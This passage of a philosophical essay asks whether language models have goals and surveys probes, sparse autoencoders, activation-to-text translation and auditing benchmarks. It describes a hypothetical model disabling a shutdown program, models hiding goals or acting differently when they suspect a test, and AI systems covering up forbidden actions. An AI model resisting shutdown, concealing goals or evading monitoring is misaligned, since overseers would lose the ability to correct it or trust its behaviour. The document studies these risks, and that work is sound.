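Rajcic and Søgaard discuss an attempt by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from activations. Its training examples came from systems trained with either sparse or dense feedback, and Xu and Rivera claimed that sparse feedback corresponds to goal-directedness. The classifier is evidence of goals only to the extent that this claim holds. Rajcic and Søgaard add that looking inside a system doesn't remove the problem of how finely to specify a goal. For example, a tennis player might aim to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time.

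Internal evidence could still rule out some of these goals. A player who has no information about the time can't be steering towards a quick win. A failed probe would be only weak evidence that the player lacks this information, though, because it might be there in a form the probe can't detect.

Chalmers considers three other methods. One is editing a model's weights. Researchers have edited a model so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and it then also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This is evidence that the model uses the edited information, but the change is fragile. When the edited model gets a prompt about a tower in Rome, it doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower. In addition, the method applies to supposed beliefs, and it is unclear how to extend it to goals.

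*Sparse autoencoders* break activations into many separate features without researchers specifying in advance what to look for. Researchers found a feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models that was active during sycophantic answers, ones that flatter the user. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature could therefore mark a disposition to flatter without representing flattery as a goal.

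Models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may state a goal in plain words. But it often leaves out important steps or gives false reasons for the answer.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects to the strategy of finding an inner state and checking whether it plays the role of a belief, a desire or an intention. It argues that even standard examples of this strategy neglect ecological considerations, and recommends starting with a study of behaviour that includes them. Chalmers's own principle about desire partly supports starting with behaviour, since applying the principle requires knowing how the system acts. But the grid study suggests that behaviour alone is not enough, because a mistaken move may result from a poor map or from an attraction to something else.

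Another, more basic problem with studying goals in fully visible grids is that the goal square was always in the prompt, so the model did not have to remember it or look for it. The researchers tried hiding parts of the grid, but GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model from 2025, made some of the same mistakes. A more capable model searching for a hidden goal would be a better counterpart to the cat at the empty mousehole.

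### A goal written in the prompt

GPT-OSS-20B moved towards the goal square because its prompt contained an instruction to do so. With a different prompt, the same model would have written a poem or translated a letter. The goal therefore seems to belong to the model and the prompt together, much as a thermostat's goal depends on how its dial is set.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that combine a language model with stored text such as memories and plans. In a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agents considered their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new, so the stored goal helped determine what the agent did next.

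According to *AI Wellbeing*, some versions of both the dispositional and interpretive accounts base beliefs and desires on how an agent is disposed to act. An agent that would look for another room if its first choice were unavailable, and invite more guests if some declined, would count as having beliefs and desires on both accounts.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply the interpretive account to cases where a model produces a new name and uses it to refer to something. They argue that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than the model's implementation details do.

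This argument also applies to the grids. Someone who assumes that the model is trying to reach the goal can predict most of its moves without looking at its weights. These predictions are least accurate in the mazes, where a third of the moves were wrong. An observer who considered only the goal in the prompt would also not expect the model to be drawn to the useless key.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat internal representations and dispositions to act as both necessary for having a mind. They argue that language models meet important conditions from several theories of representation. They are more tentative about whether models have dispositions to act, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as promoting a goal. A model that pursued something in one conversation but abandoned it when the wording changed slightly would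 have at most a weak disposition to pursue it.

A model is also idle much of the time. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a particular time, from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights.

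Suppose a language agent has agreed to book a table if a friend emails to accept an invitation. No email has arrived, so the model is not calculating anything. If the program is running and would call the model when an email came, the agent is disposed to book the table, like the thermostat heater on a mild day. If someone has switched off the program, the agent lacks that disposition, like the unplugged heater, even though its stored goal and weights are the same.

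### Two explanations for resisting shutdown

Different goals can explain the same worrying behaviour. Suppose a model is working through a list of tasks when it learns that its computer is about to shut down. It disables the shutdown program and continues working. It may be trying to preserve itself, or it may have concluded from its instructions that finishing the tasks mattered more than allowing the shutdown.

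A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving another copy the same tasks with one added sentence saying it must allow the shutdown even if this leaves the tasks unfinished. If ambiguous instructions caused the original problem, this copy should let the computer shut down. If it still disables the program, misunderstanding becomes a much less plausible explanation.

Compliance would be less conclusive. The model might prefer to stay on, but too weakly to disobey a clear instruction, or it might suspect a test. The researcher could also vary what the shutdown would affect. In one version, the tasks are already complete, so only a model with a goal of staying on has a reason to resist. In another, the shutdown would stop a separate program that is needed for the tasks but leave the model running. A model whose only goal is to complete the tasks would resist only in the second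 version.

Like devaluation in rats, these tests remove one possible reason for the behaviour and leave the others.

### Goals that outputs do not reveal

A model that is concealing a goal may behave well in every test it recognises. Researchers can look for signs of concealment in its written reasoning, but this may be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

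Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate activations into ordinary text. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. They train the copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

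This method avoids one limitation of probes, because researchers don't have to decide in advance which fact to look for. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Good behaviour in such cases is not reliable evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't believe it was being tested.

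However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A false statement in a description could still help the second copy reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but they also checked their main findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt.

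Researchers usually don't know what a model is concealing, so it is difficult to measure how well any method finds concealed goals. One solution is to train a model to misbehave in a particular way and then have investigators who haven't been told about the misbehaviour try to discover it. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with hidden behaviours to evaluate such investigations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on an intentionally misaligned model, with AI agents as the investigators. Agents that could read the translated activations did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

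These results are encouraging, but a goal that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that develops by accident, because planting it may leave unusually clear traces and the investigators know there is something to find. A hidden behaviour is also not necessarily a hidden goal. A model could have learned to give a certain kind of bad advice as a fixed response, without being disposed to cause the same harm another way if someone blocked its advice.

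Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding the cause often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation influenced it. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

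Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a monitor indicates that a model is pursuing a hidden goal, investigators still have to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model had that goal.
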